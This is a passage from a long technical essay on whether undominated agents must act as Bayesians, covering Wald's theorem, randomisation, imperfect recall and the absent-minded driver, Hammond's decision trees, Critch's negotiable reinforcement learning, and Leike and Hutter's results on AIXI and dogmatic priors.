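The claim that undominated agents act as if Bayesian is therefore false for agents that can't randomise. A deterministic program with these three actions may take the safe one. No other policy available to it does at least as well in both states, yet no prior makes the safe action maximise expected payoff. There could even be a sensible reason to take it, because 2 is the most the program can be sure of getting.

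Demski favoured the theorem because it compares an agent's policy only with others the agent could follow, and a program with no random device can't follow the mixture. Adding such a device is easy and sensible engineering, but it changes the argument.

Having a coin isn't enough, because the agent must also value the mixture at its average. In the first state the mixture never actually pays 5.5. It pays 1 or 10, and an agent that wants to be sure of at least 2 will stick to the safe action with or without a coin. (Another agent that trusts no prior might welcome the coin as a hedge between the states.)

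The usual justification for averaging payoffs is that they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but those come from preferences over lotteries with known chances. So an argument that was meant to derive probabilities from the avoidance of waste assumes an agent that already treats some probabilities in the Bayesian way. The argument still extends this treatment from coins to states with no given chances.

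### Writing the coins into the states

Demski concedes that the argument depends more on mixing than on the chances of observations. He again replies by splitting each state according to how the coin lands. The example then has four states, and a policy that follows the coin has a definite payoff in each.

| Policy | First state, heads | First state, tails | Second state, heads | Second state, tails |
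|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| L on heads, R on tails | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| R on heads, L on tails | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Neither coin policy dominates the safe action any more, because each yields 1 in at least one state. But the safe action still isn't best for any prior over the four states, since under every prior either always playing L or always playing R averages at least 5.5. So splitting the states doesn't help by itself, because it makes the safe action undominated again without making it best for any prior.

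To restore the dominance, the agent must be able to judge, within each original state, that 1 on heads and 10 on tails is better than 2 either way. Demski relies here on a theorem from Pivato's *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* (2011). The theorem concerns an agent that ranks infinite lists of outcomes, which in this case would have one outcome for each way the coins could fall. The ranking must be separable, meaning that entries on which two lists agree don't affect which list is better. It must also be permutation-invariant, meaning that rearranging the entries leaves a list exactly as good. Under these conditions, the agent ranks any two lists that differ in finitely many places by adding up a utility for each entry.

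These conditions contain no probabilities, so the reply makes some progress. But permutation-invariance has much the same effect as assuming them. An agent that doesn't mind whether it gets 10 on heads and 1 on tails or the other way round is treating heads and tails as equally likely. If the coin landed heads nine times in ten, a sensible agent would prefer to get the 10 on heads. Demski can't derive this indifference from dominance, because an agent that is certain of heads can still avoid every dominated policy.

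Demski's sketch also faces a technical difficulty. If each entry in the list corresponds to an infinite sequence of tosses, a policy that depends on the first toss differs from the safe action in infinitely many places. Pivato has a second result for such lists, but it requires a weak form of continuity, the condition Demski wanted to drop. A full version of Demski's sketch may avoid this problem.

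Demski seems to replace numerical chances with a judgement that coins are symmetric. This is a milder assumption, and most people would accept it for a well-made coin, but it is still an assumption about which results are equally likely.

### Noise in place of a coin

Many agents don't need to randomise because their observations are noisy. In *Relations among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures*, Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) consider problems with finitely many states and actions in which the observation varies continuously, so no exact value has positive probability in any state. They prove that for every mixed policy there is an unmixed one with the same risk in every state.

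Suppose the agent in the example first sees a reading between 0 and 1. In the first state, all readings are equally likely. In the second, higher readings are more likely, and the chance of a reading below x is x². The reading then falls between 1/4 and 3/4 with chance 1/2 in the first state and 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 in the second. If the agent plays L in that range and R outside it, it gets 5.5 on average in each state, just as if it had tossed a fair coin. The general proof uses a theorem of Lyapunov's, by which, for any chance, there is a single set of readings with exactly that chance in every state.

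Using the reading as a coin flip wastes the information in it. If the agent plays R when the reading is below 1/2 and L when it is above, it gets 5.5 in the first state and 7.75 in the second.

A digital agent has finitely many inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it exactly. But if each input is improbable, changing the response to any one of them barely affects the policy's risks, so the set of achievable risks is nearly convex. In this example, even very coarse noise is enough. If a coin's bias is 1/4 in one state and 3/4 in the other, an agent that sees one toss can play R after tails and L after heads, and it will average 7.75 in each state.

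A pseudo-random number generator can also stand in for a coin. If the program takes its seed from the clock, the seed is one more noisy observation. If the seed is fixed, the program is deterministic. In either case, the averages are correct only if nothing in the environment reacts to the draw, as a predictor might.

Later work extends the 1951 result. *On the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (2006) allows infinite sets of actions. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) covers an agent that moves through a series of situations and collects several kinds of payoff, with later payoffs counting for less. If no single situation ever has a positive probability, then for any policy there is a fixed rule, with one action for each situation, that matches it on every kind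 of payoff. With finitely many situations and actions, fixed rules achieve only finitely many combinations of payoffs, and the agent has to randomise to achieve those in between. The 2018 theorem covers several payoffs in one known environment, so it doesn't by itself show that an agent unsure of its environment can do without randomising.

### An agent that forgets its own moves

An agent that acts several times can randomise in two ways. It can pick a whole policy at random at the start and stick to it, which is the kind of mixing Wald's argument uses, or it can make a fresh random choice at each step. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved that the second method can always reproduce the first if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it remembers everything it knew earlier and every choice it made. Textbooks usually give only this result, but Foo and Schipper (2025) point out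 in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that Kuhn also proved the converse, that the agent must have perfect recall if every mixture of whole policies has a step-by-step equivalent.

To see why memory matters, suppose an agent wants to play L twice with probability 1/2 and R twice with probability 1/2. With perfect recall, it can toss a coin to choose its first move and then repeat it. An agent that has forgotten its first move can't do this. If it plays L with probability p at the first step and q at the second, then pq and (1 − p)(1 − q) must both equal 1/2. That requires p + q = 1, but then pq is at most 1/4. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, has a similar one-player example.

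The dents can therefore return even when the agent can randomise freely. Let two Ls yield 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, two Rs yield 10 and 1, and a mismatch yield nothing. If the forgetful agent tosses a fair coin at each step, it gets two Ls a quarter of the time and two Rs a quarter of the time, for an average of 2.75 in each state. No other step-by-step policy dominates this one. Favouring L lowers the payoff in the first state, favouring R lowers it in the second, and favouring L at one step and R at the other produces more mismatches. But under any prior, either always playing L or always playing R averages at least 5.5. So tossing at each step is undominated but, like the safe action earlier, is not Bayes-optimal for any prior.

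The agent can fix this with one coin toss at the start, provided that it can look up the result at both steps. It then averages 5.5 in each state. A shared draw like this removes the dents whatever else the agent forgets, because the agent can again mix whole policies.

An agent can mix whole policies only if it knows what they are. Foo and Schipper study players who are unaware of some of their own future actions, and note that such a player can't mix at the outset over plans that use those actions.

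### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, leaving at the first exit 0, and driving past both 1. The exits look alike, and when the driver reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

He has only two fixed plans. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1, so any mixture of the two plans gives him at most 1 on average. If he instead tosses a fair coin at each exit, he averages 1.25. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he averages 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

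The absent-minded driver gains from randomising because the same probability p applies at both exits, so it appears squared in the formula. If an agent never returns to a situation it can't distinguish from an earlier one, none of its probabilities is multiplied by itself in its expected payoff. The agent can then move each probability to 0 or 1, one at a time, without doing worse. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this, following a 1957 result of Isbell's. Such an agent may need to randomise to avoid dominated policies, but once it has a prior, it never strictly needs to.

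The driver's case is consistent with Wald's theorem, provided that the available policies include randomising at each exit. There is only one state, so an undominated policy is a best one. But his case is hard to reconcile with the familiar picture of a Bayesian agent that updates its beliefs and then picks what looks best. Under the best policy he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three. If he counts these visits equally, he should believe at any exit that he is at the first with probability 3/5. With that belief, Piccione and Rubinstein's formula for choosing a new p gives a 1/3 chance of continuing, which contradicts the plan's 2/3.

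In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. The conflict disappears if the driver chooses only what to do at the present exit and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other. Continuing at the first exit then pays 2 on average, and continuing at the second pays 1, so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

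### Restarts and copies

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give several reasons why an AI agent might have imperfect recall even with plenty of storage. Privacy rules may require it to delete what it has learned. The same program may run in many places at once, without each copy knowing what the others know. Someone may have run it in a simulation first, to check that it was trustworthy. One of their examples is a recommendation system on many phones that have no contact with the company during the day. If the system follows a fixed rule, every phone shows the same content and the company learns little, so each phone should randomise separately.

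An agent that someone restarts without its notes is like the driver because it can't tell whether it has been in the same situation before. Whether fresh random choices or a shared draw would help it more depends on the task. The driver needs a new toss at each exit, and one toss shared between both exits would be useless to him. The agent that has to match L with L or R with R needs the shared toss, which it could get from a random seed stored where every copy can read it. A record of past moves would be better than either, since the driver would get a payoff of 4 if he could count exits.

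Forgetting also makes dominated policies harder to avoid. An agent with perfect recall can find a best policy efficiently when the whole decision tree is written out. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method is efficient in every case. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built a suite of 61 such problems and found that a leading commercial solver converged only on tiny ones. They therefore looked for policies that the agent can't improve by deviating at a single step. Their algorithms find these much faster, but such a policy can still be a poor one. Suppose two Ls score 1, two Rs score 10 and a mismatch scores 0, whatever the state. Always playing L is then dominated by always playing R, but an agent that always plays L would score less if it changed either move alone.

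## Does the theorem hold for an agent that acts many times?

Wald's theory covers sequential problems, although people often take his theorem to be about one-off decisions. The theory already covered them when Wald (1949) proved the main results again under weaker conditions in *Statistical Decision Functions*. In the same year, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the choice, at each stage, between taking a final action and sampling further at a cost. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) continued this work in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*.

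Suppose the agent in the coin problem may toss the coin as often as it likes, and each toss adds c > 0 to its loss. If it tosses three times and goes with the majority, it is wrong with probability 5/32 whichever bias is the true one, so its risk is 5/32 + 3c in both states. But when the first two tosses agree, the third can't change the majority. An agent that skips the third toss in those cases gives the same answers and needs the third toss only 3/8 of the time. Its risk is 5/32 + 2.375c in both states, so its policy dominates always tossing three times.

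In these problems, actions don't change what happens next. The statistician's choices affect how much he sees and what he pays for it, but not how the coin lands. But an agent that spends money, moves objects or edits a database changes the situation it will face at its next step.

### A whole policy as one decision

The finite theorem extends to an agent that acts many times if we treat each whole environment as a state and the choice of a policy as the only decision. An environment specifies the probability of each possible next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, after any such history. The probability of a complete history is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations. The policy's expected payoff in that environment is the average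 payoff of the complete histories, weighted by their probabilities.

Each policy is again a list of numbers, one per state, and mixing policies averages the lists. The separating-line argument works exactly as before, because it never used anything about a policy except its list. The conditions are these:

- The list of environments is finite, and every complete history has a fixed, finite payoff.
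- The agent acts a fixed number of times, with finitely many actions and observations at each step.
- The agent can mix whole policies, either with one random draw at the start that it can look up later or, if it has perfect recall, with fresh draws along the way.
- The environment responds to what the agent does, and not to its policy directly.

With a finite list of environments and finite payoffs, every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, even if the agent acts forever. But without a fixed horizon, there may be no undominated policies. For example, if stopping on day n gives a payoff of 1 − 1/n and never stopping gives 0, then whatever the agent plans, it could do better by stopping later. With a fixed horizon, there are only finitely many unmixed policies, so at least one is undominated. The sharper result for all-finite problems, with a prior that gives every environment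 positive weight, also holds in this case.

The number of policies is finite but enormous. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an unmixed policy for three steps has to specify seven actions, which gives 128 policies. For ten steps it has to specify 1,023 actions, which gives more than 10^307 policies. *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto Efficient*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that this may be a reason for an agent to have something like beliefs. An agent that makes many decisions on different pieces of information may find it simpler to reason about the possible worlds behind the information than about the information alone. The essay presents this step as more speculative than the rest of its argument, and this point about efficiency doesn't come from Wald's theorem.

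### Two pulls

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers, twice. The safe lever always pays 0.5. The risky lever always pays 1 in state G and always pays 0 in state B, so a single pull reveals the state. The agent wants the largest total. There are six unmixed policies that differ in what they do:

| Policy | Total in G | Total in B | Chances of G for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1/3 or less |
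| Try risky, keep it only if it pays | 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 or more |
| Safe, then risky | 1.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Risky, then safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Always risky | 2 | 0 | only 1 |
| Try risky, keep it only if it doesn't pay | 1.5 | 0 | none |

Only the first two policies are undominated. If G has probability p, always pulling the safe lever averages 1 and trying the risky lever averages 0.5 + 1.5p, so they tie at p = 1/3.

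"Safe, then risky" is dominated, because trying the risky lever first does just as well in B and better in G. Yet neither choice would be dominated in a problem with only one pull, where the safe lever gives 0.5 in both states and the risky lever gives 1 in G and 0 in B. The problem is the order of the pulls. An agent that is ever going to try the risky lever should do so while it can still use what it learns.

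Looking for a prior that would make this policy optimal leads to the same conclusion. Starting with the safe lever is optimal only if p is at most 1/3. Since a safe pull reveals nothing, the agent's p should be the same at the second pull, where the risky lever is the better choice only if p is at least 1/2. So although each pull is optimal under some prior, no single prior makes both optimal.

The effect grows with the number of pulls. Over N pulls, trying the risky lever at once gives a total of N in G and (N − 1)/2 in B. Waiting for k safe pulls before trying it lowers the total in G by k/2 and leaves the total in B unchanged, so trying it at once dominates every such delay. Never trying it is still undominated, since no other policy gets N/2 in B, but it is Bayes-optimal only if the probability of G is at most 1/(N + 1), which is 1/100 for 99 pulls.

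### Plans and steps

Dominance is therefore a standard for whole policies, judged before the agent begins, and it seldom rules out a single act. In the example, either lever is a reasonable first pull, and whether that pull belongs to a dominated policy depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Sometimes even a complete run doesn't show whether the agent's policy is dominated. If an observer sees the agent pull the risky lever, get nothing and switch to the safe one, the agent may be following the second policy in the table, which is undominated, or the fourth, which is dominated. The two policies differ only in what the agent would have done if the risky lever had paid.

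As in the coin problem, an undominated policy may not be the best one given the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an agent gives G a chance of 0.4 and picks the lever with the higher expected payoff on the next pull. It pulls the safe lever twice and averages 1, although by its own estimate trying the risky lever would average 1.1. An observer who assumed that the agent was planning ahead would wrongly conclude that it gave G a chance of at most 1/3.

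The test does not constrain some later choices. A policy's average payoff weights what happens after each history by that history's probability, so the agent's response to a history with zero probability doesn't affect the average. If the prior puts all its weight on G, for instance, it doesn't matter what the agent would do after the risky lever failed to pay. A prior that is positive everywhere removes this gap, but the agent's own policy can also give a history zero probability. An agent that always pulls the safe lever never finds out what the risky one does. Its policy could include the instruction "if I have somehow pulled the risky lever and it paid, go back to the safe one", and its totals would still be 1 and 1. This would matter if the agent's motor slipped or another program pulled the risky lever for it, because the agent would then carry out an instruction that avoiding dominance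 had done nothing to improve.

The reduction also assumes that an agent that adopts a plan will carry it out, but many agents decide again at each step. An agent that maximises expected payoff and updates by Bayes' rule would still have no reason to depart from its plan, because any better way to continue after a history with positive probability would also have raised the original plan's expected payoff.

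Other ways of deciding can lead an agent to follow a dominated policy. Suppose an agent wants to minimize its worst-case risk in the original coin problem, with one free toss. In advance, its best plan is to match the toss, which has a risk of 1/4 in both states. Then the coin lands heads. Both biases are still possible, so naming either one has a worst-case loss of 1, whereas choosing between them at random has a worst-case expected loss of 1/2. The agent therefore guesses at random. It would do the same after tails, so its risk is 1/2 in both states. The agent applies its rule correctly at each step, but its original plan, which was undominated, dominates the policy it actually follows.

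So an argument for agents that replan must cover how their choices at different times fit together. *Complete Class* and Wald's own work don't address this, but the economist Peter Hammond does.

### Hammond's decision trees

Hammond's 1988 argument starts from behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses, a chance event occurs or the agent learns something about the state. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) updates the argument and illustrates its motive with a story from Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. If he bought the radio with the car, his choice would depend on how the options were arranged,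 and he can see in advance that he would regret it.

The original argument has three main premises. First, if two decision trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent's behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Hammond calls this *consequentialism*. Second, at any point in a tree, the agent must choose as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Third, these conditions must hold for all finite decision trees, including ones that the agent will never face.

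Hammond derives both von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition and Savage's *sure-thing principle* from this. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and faces a tree in which a chance event either gives it Z or lets it choose between X and Y. If it gets to choose, it takes X, as it would if that were the whole problem. The whole tree makes two gambles achievable, "X or Z" and "Y or Z", and the agent ends up with the first. By consequentialism, it must also pick the first when offered the two gambles directly, as independence requires. Replacing the chance event with an uncertain state gives the sure-thing principle, by which results that two options share in some states don't affect which option is better. Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* summarises the further results. Adding continuity yields a utility function, and two further conditions yield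 a unique probability for each state, which the agent revises by Bayes' rule.

All of these probabilities have to be positive. Hammond's premises constrain the agent's choices everywhere in a tree, including on branches that it has no chance of reaching, where a choice can't affect the overall consequences. If the trees could contain chance events of probability zero, the premises would imply that the agent is indifferent between all lotteries. Wald's theorem has the opposite defect, since it doesn't constrain choices on these zero-probability branches at all. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond acknowledges that his earlier work didn't treat zero probabilities satisfactorily, and extends the theory to allow infinitely small but nonzero probabilities.

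Hammond's argument does not show that an agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates. The agent in his *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* must always find at least one option acceptable, and if it finds both members of a pair acceptable, they count as equally good. In the comments on Grilo (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni objected that this shows only that one can *represent* the agent's behaviour as complete, and Grilo agreed. But Hammond's premises do more than relabel gaps in preference as ties, because they also exclude the agent with the egg and the album.

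To see this, suppose the agent accepts either the egg or the album from that pair, and either the album or the egg minus a dollar from that pair, but takes only the better deal when it chooses between the two egg options. Now make all three options achievable, in three differently shaped trees:

1. The agent may take the album or go on to choose between the egg and the egg minus a dollar. It never ends up with the egg minus a dollar, so by consequentialism it can't in the other trees either.
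2. The agent may take the egg or go on to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. If it went on, the egg minus a dollar would be acceptable, which the first tree has ruled out. So it takes the egg, and the egg is the only acceptable result.
3. The agent may take the egg minus a dollar or go on to choose between the egg and the album. To get the egg it must go on, but then the album is acceptable too, which contradicts the result of the second tree.

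Thornley's agent avoids the contradiction because it violates the premise about the rest of the tree: what it accepts depends on what it has already turned down. Hammond's argument therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Thornley and his critics, but it does show where an agent with gaps in its preferences has to depart from Hammond's account of rational behaviour. Thornley would willingly accept that departure.

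### What the critics say

The longest-running objection concerns people who care about a gamble as a whole. In the standard example, from Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 89 pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first except that the 89 tickets pay nothing instead of $1 million under both options, so the pair of preferences violates independence.

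*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) turns this into a sequence, following the economist Mark Machina. Frieda, who has these preferences, first learns whether one of the 89 tickets has come up. If not, she must choose between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. She faces this choice in both versions of the problem, and she takes the certain million. In the second version, this gives her an 11 per cent chance of $1 million overall, which is not what she would have picked at the start.

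Hammond counts this as a failure. The philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld and Edward McClennen disagree with him, for different reasons. Seidenfeld holds that Frieda did nothing irrational, because the better plan wasn't really available to someone who would abandon it. McClennen thinks that abandoning the plan would be irrational, but that she can keep her preferences and stick to the plan. According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, each is right under one account of what Frieda is trying to achieve. She should take the million if her aim at each moment is the best gamble then available, but take the risk if her aim is still the best gamble as seen from the start. Hammond needs both standards at once, and the paper finds no single account of her aims that supports both.

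Frieda's choice isn't dominated, because if the last ticket comes up she does better than she would have done under her plan. To get a dominated choice, we have to add something, such as an offer at the start to bind her to the riskier plan for a small fee. She will accept if she expects to abandon the plan otherwise. She then loses the fee whichever ticket comes up, since she could have stuck to the plan for free. The paper grants that this is a real failure for someone who cares only about outcomes, but argues that they can avoid it without giving up Allais's preferences.

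The choice between these critics matters a good deal for Wald's theorem. The reduction to a single decision works for an agent of McClennen's kind, which picks a plan and sticks to it, but not for an agent of Seidenfeld's kind, which wouldn't carry out some of the policies on the list.

In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different problem with arguments like Hammond's, which need the same outcome to appear at several places in a decision tree. If an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and the agent cares about which choices it has made, the same outcome can't appear in two places. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on a simple agent that cares only about money, and rejecting any rule that fails there. He thinks expected utility maximisation is probably the simplest rule that passes, but he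 doesn't think this would prove that everyone should follow it.

Hammond writes that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He claims only that they show rival theories must explain how to make decisions in sequence. The worst-case agent with the coin illustrates why that demand is fair.

### A theorem about final outcomes

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell take a different approach to agents that act many times. Their agent moves through a series of situations. It always knows which situation it is in, and its action determines the next one. Only the final situation has any value. They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final situations have equal value.

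Their example is an agent that can move from any situation to any other but always stays where it is. If it starts in situation A, it chooses A over all the others, so A must be at least as valuable as any of them. The same holds for every other starting situation, so all the situations must be equally valuable.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Suppose the agent can reach either A or B from each of two situations, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. If its policy is optimal, this inconsistency means that A and B must be equally good at that time, and so must the final situations it goes on to reach from them. A policy fits only the trivial assignment exactly when such inconsistencies link all the final situations together.

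*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* offers a useful reply to Shah's objection that every policy maximises some payoff. Wentworth and Lorell accept the objection if payoffs can also be assigned to the earlier steps, but say that coherence constrains behaviour when the agent acts now for the sake of something later. A reader asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have values of that restricted kind. The theorem assumes such values and doesn't argue for them.

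The theorem isn't a multi-step version of Wald's. It doesn't involve dominance, and it derives values, whereas Wald's derives a prior. It also assumes that the agent has no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent can't see its situation, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem with two levers. The theorem also doesn't show that staying put is wasteful. An agent that has preferential gaps between all the final situations, and moves only when it strictly prefers the result, would stay put forever and never end up with anything it regards as worse.

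### Principals with different beliefs

The sequential theorem is also useful when an agent acts for several people. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) is about two principals who jointly build a machine that acts over a fixed number of steps. They have different utility functions and different beliefs about the environment, and each knows what the other believes. The machine can make a random draw at the start and store the result. Critch calls a policy *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for both principals, each judging by their own beliefs.

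As in Demski's version for groups, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the two principals' expected utilities. Critch then treats the weights as the probabilities of a hidden coin toss that picks one principal, whose beliefs are then true and whose utility alone counts. The policy is optimal for this imaginary problem, so the machine acts as though it were updating its beliefs about how the coin landed. After each observation, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to that observation.

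In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. If the robot starts with equal weights on Alice and Bob, seeing red changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can follow this policy, and that any such robot is worse than the policy for at least one of them, by that person's own estimate.

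The two-lever problem is a special case. Suppose one principal is certain of G, the other is certain of B, and both want the largest total. The starting weights are then a prior, and the changes in them are ordinary Bayesian updating. A safe pull doesn't change the weights, because both principals predicted its result, while a payment from the risky lever moves all the weight to the principal who believed in G. The example also shows that Critch's standard is weaker than avoiding dominance. Always pulling the risky lever is Pareto optimal in his sense, because no policy beats its total of 2 in G, but it is dominated by the policy of trying that lever and staying with it only if it pays. Critch states his updating rule as a requirement after every history, but it constrains a policy only after histories the policy can reach, because instructions for other histories make no difference, as with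 the always-safe agent's unused instruction.

The policy is a bet between Alice and Bob, and both expect to gain from it only because they disagree about the chance of red. If the true chance is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, whereas an even split gives a total of 40, so at least one of them does worse than under the split, whatever q is.

The loser will also want to change this plan. Once the robot has seen red, Bob expects nothing from it. If the two of them renegotiated and gave the robot equal weights again, it would split the cake, and each would get 20. If they expected to do this every time, neither could count on the 27 that made the original policy attractive. Critch's result therefore depends on the machine carrying out the policy its principals chose at the start, just as the reduction to a single decision depends on an agent acting alone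 carrying out the policy it chose at the start.

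## What does dominance rule out when any environment is possible?

Whether a policy is dominated depends on which states are considered. Suppose we add states without changing the available policies or their payoffs in the old states. A dominated policy then becomes undominated if every policy that used to dominate it does worse than it in at least one new state.

Adding states can also make an undominated policy dominated, but only by breaking a tie. If a rival dominates the policy on the long list, it does at least as well in every old state. It can't do better in any of them, or it would have dominated the policy on the short list too. So the two tie in every old state, and the rival does better in a new one. For example, the agent that always pulls the safe lever lost nothing by having an unused instruction to abandon the risky lever if it ever paid. If we add a state in which the agent's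 motor slips on the first turn and the risky lever always pays, the agent loses 0.5 by following that instruction, so dominance now excludes the version of the policy that includes it.

Apart from such ties, dominance never excludes more policies when the list gets longer, and it often excludes fewer. In the two-lever problem, where the risky lever pays in state G but not in state B, pulling the safe lever and then the risky one was dominated. Now add three states:

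- In T, a trap, pulling the risky lever on the first turn ends all payoffs, but pulling it on the second turn pays 1.
- In L, the risky lever pays nothing the first time the agent pulls it and 1 the second time, like a pump that needs priming.
- In M, the risky lever pays 1 the first time and nothing the second, and pulling it makes the safe lever pay 1 from then on.

| Policy | G | B | T | L | M |
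|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Try risky, keep it only if it pays | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe, then risky | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky, then safe | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always risky | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Try risky, keep it only if it doesn't pay | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The trap alone is enough to keep "safe, then risky" from being dominated, because it is the only policy that gets more than 1 there. With only G, B and T, that policy is Bayes-optimal whenever B has a probability of at most 1/2 and T is at least a third as likely as G. With all five states, none of the six policies is dominated, even by a mixture. "Always safe" is the only policy that gets 1 in B. Two policies get 2 in G and two get 2 in M, and within each pair one does better in B and the other does better in L.

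### Every computable environment

Nobody can list in advance the environments that a general-purpose agent will meet, so theorists who study such agents often consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their standard model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. The list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate, or at least approach from below. The payoff is a weighted sum of the rewards, in which later rewards count for less and the total is finite. A *universal prior* gives every environment on the list a positive probability. In the usual version, each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's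 prior probability. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected payoff under such a prior.

No program can run AIXI, but researchers still treat it as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on a measure of "universal intelligence", which is the average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is optimal in this sense by definition, because it is the agent that maximises this average.

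Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is undominated, or *Pareto optimal*, across all these environments. This looked like an endorsement that didn't depend on the choice of prior. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every other policy is undominated too. Their proof supposes that some rival dominates a given policy, and derives a contradiction:

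1. The rival must do better in at least one environment. So there is some history, which both policies could produce, after which they choose different actions while later rewards still count.
2. Build a new environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history, whatever the agent does. It then checks the agent's next action. If it is the one the given policy would take, the reward is 1 forever. Otherwise the reward is 0 forever.
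3. In this environment, both policies earn the same until they diverge. The given policy then earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing.
4. A program for the new environment only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment is therefore on the list, even if no program could compute the given policy. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. The extended proof uses an environment that rewards an action the given policy takes with a higher probability than the rival does, so randomising doesn't help the rival.

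The result applies to behaviour that looks plainly wasteful. An agent that burns a banknote every morning is undominated, because some computable environment rewards it forever for burning the first one. The victim of a money pump is undominated for the same reason. We can call the victim's payments wasted only if we assume that they bring no later reward.

Leike and Hutter remark that the environment in their proof is quite small. It needs only finitely many internal states, one for each step of the stored history and two for what follows. The result therefore holds for any list that contains all environments of this simple kind, not just the full list.

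If the agent acts a fixed number of times, with finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many histories. A finite list of environments is then enough, with one for each history and each action that could follow it. Every policy is undominated on this list, so by the finite theorem every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that gives every environment positive weight. The uniform prior works for all of them. Among the environments that replay the same history but reward different actions, any deterministic policy takes the rewarded action in exactly one, so all policies have the same expected reward under this prior.

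### The dogmatic prior

It is easy to make a policy Bayes-optimal for *some* prior on such a list. If the prior puts all its weight on an environment where the reward never varies, every policy is equally good. Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior hardly constrains the agent more, even though it must give some weight to every computable environment.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs an *indifference prior* for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. The prior is universal, but all policies do equally well under it. In effect, it scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the environment. Since the agent doesn't know the string, no action is better than any other.

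Their *dogmatic prior* is more alarming. The construction starts with any computable policy, any universal prior, and a small threshold, say 0.01. It adds an environment that behaves as the starting prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. The new prior mixes this punishing environment with the starting prior, giving the environment 100 times as much weight. The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps some probability.

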